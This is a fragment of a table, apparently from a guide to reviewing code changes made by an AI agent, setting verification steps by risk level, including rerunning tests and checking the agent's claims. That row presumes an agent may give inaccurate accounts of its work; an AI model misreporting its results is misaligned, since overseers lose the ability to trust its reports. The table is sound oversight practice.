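| **Mutation testing** | skip | skip | changed lines, if the tool is already set up | changed lines, with an explanation of every survivor |
| **Checking the real product** | try it once | compare one month with a known total | complete one user's task | automated tests of complete tasks, including payments or logins that the system must refuse |
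| **Checking the agent's report** | skip | rerun the tests and sample other claims | rerun the tests on the final commit and sample other claims | rerun the tests on the final commit and check every claim |
| **Approval** | the developer | the developer | one reviewer | one reviewer and the rule's owner, then a gradual release |
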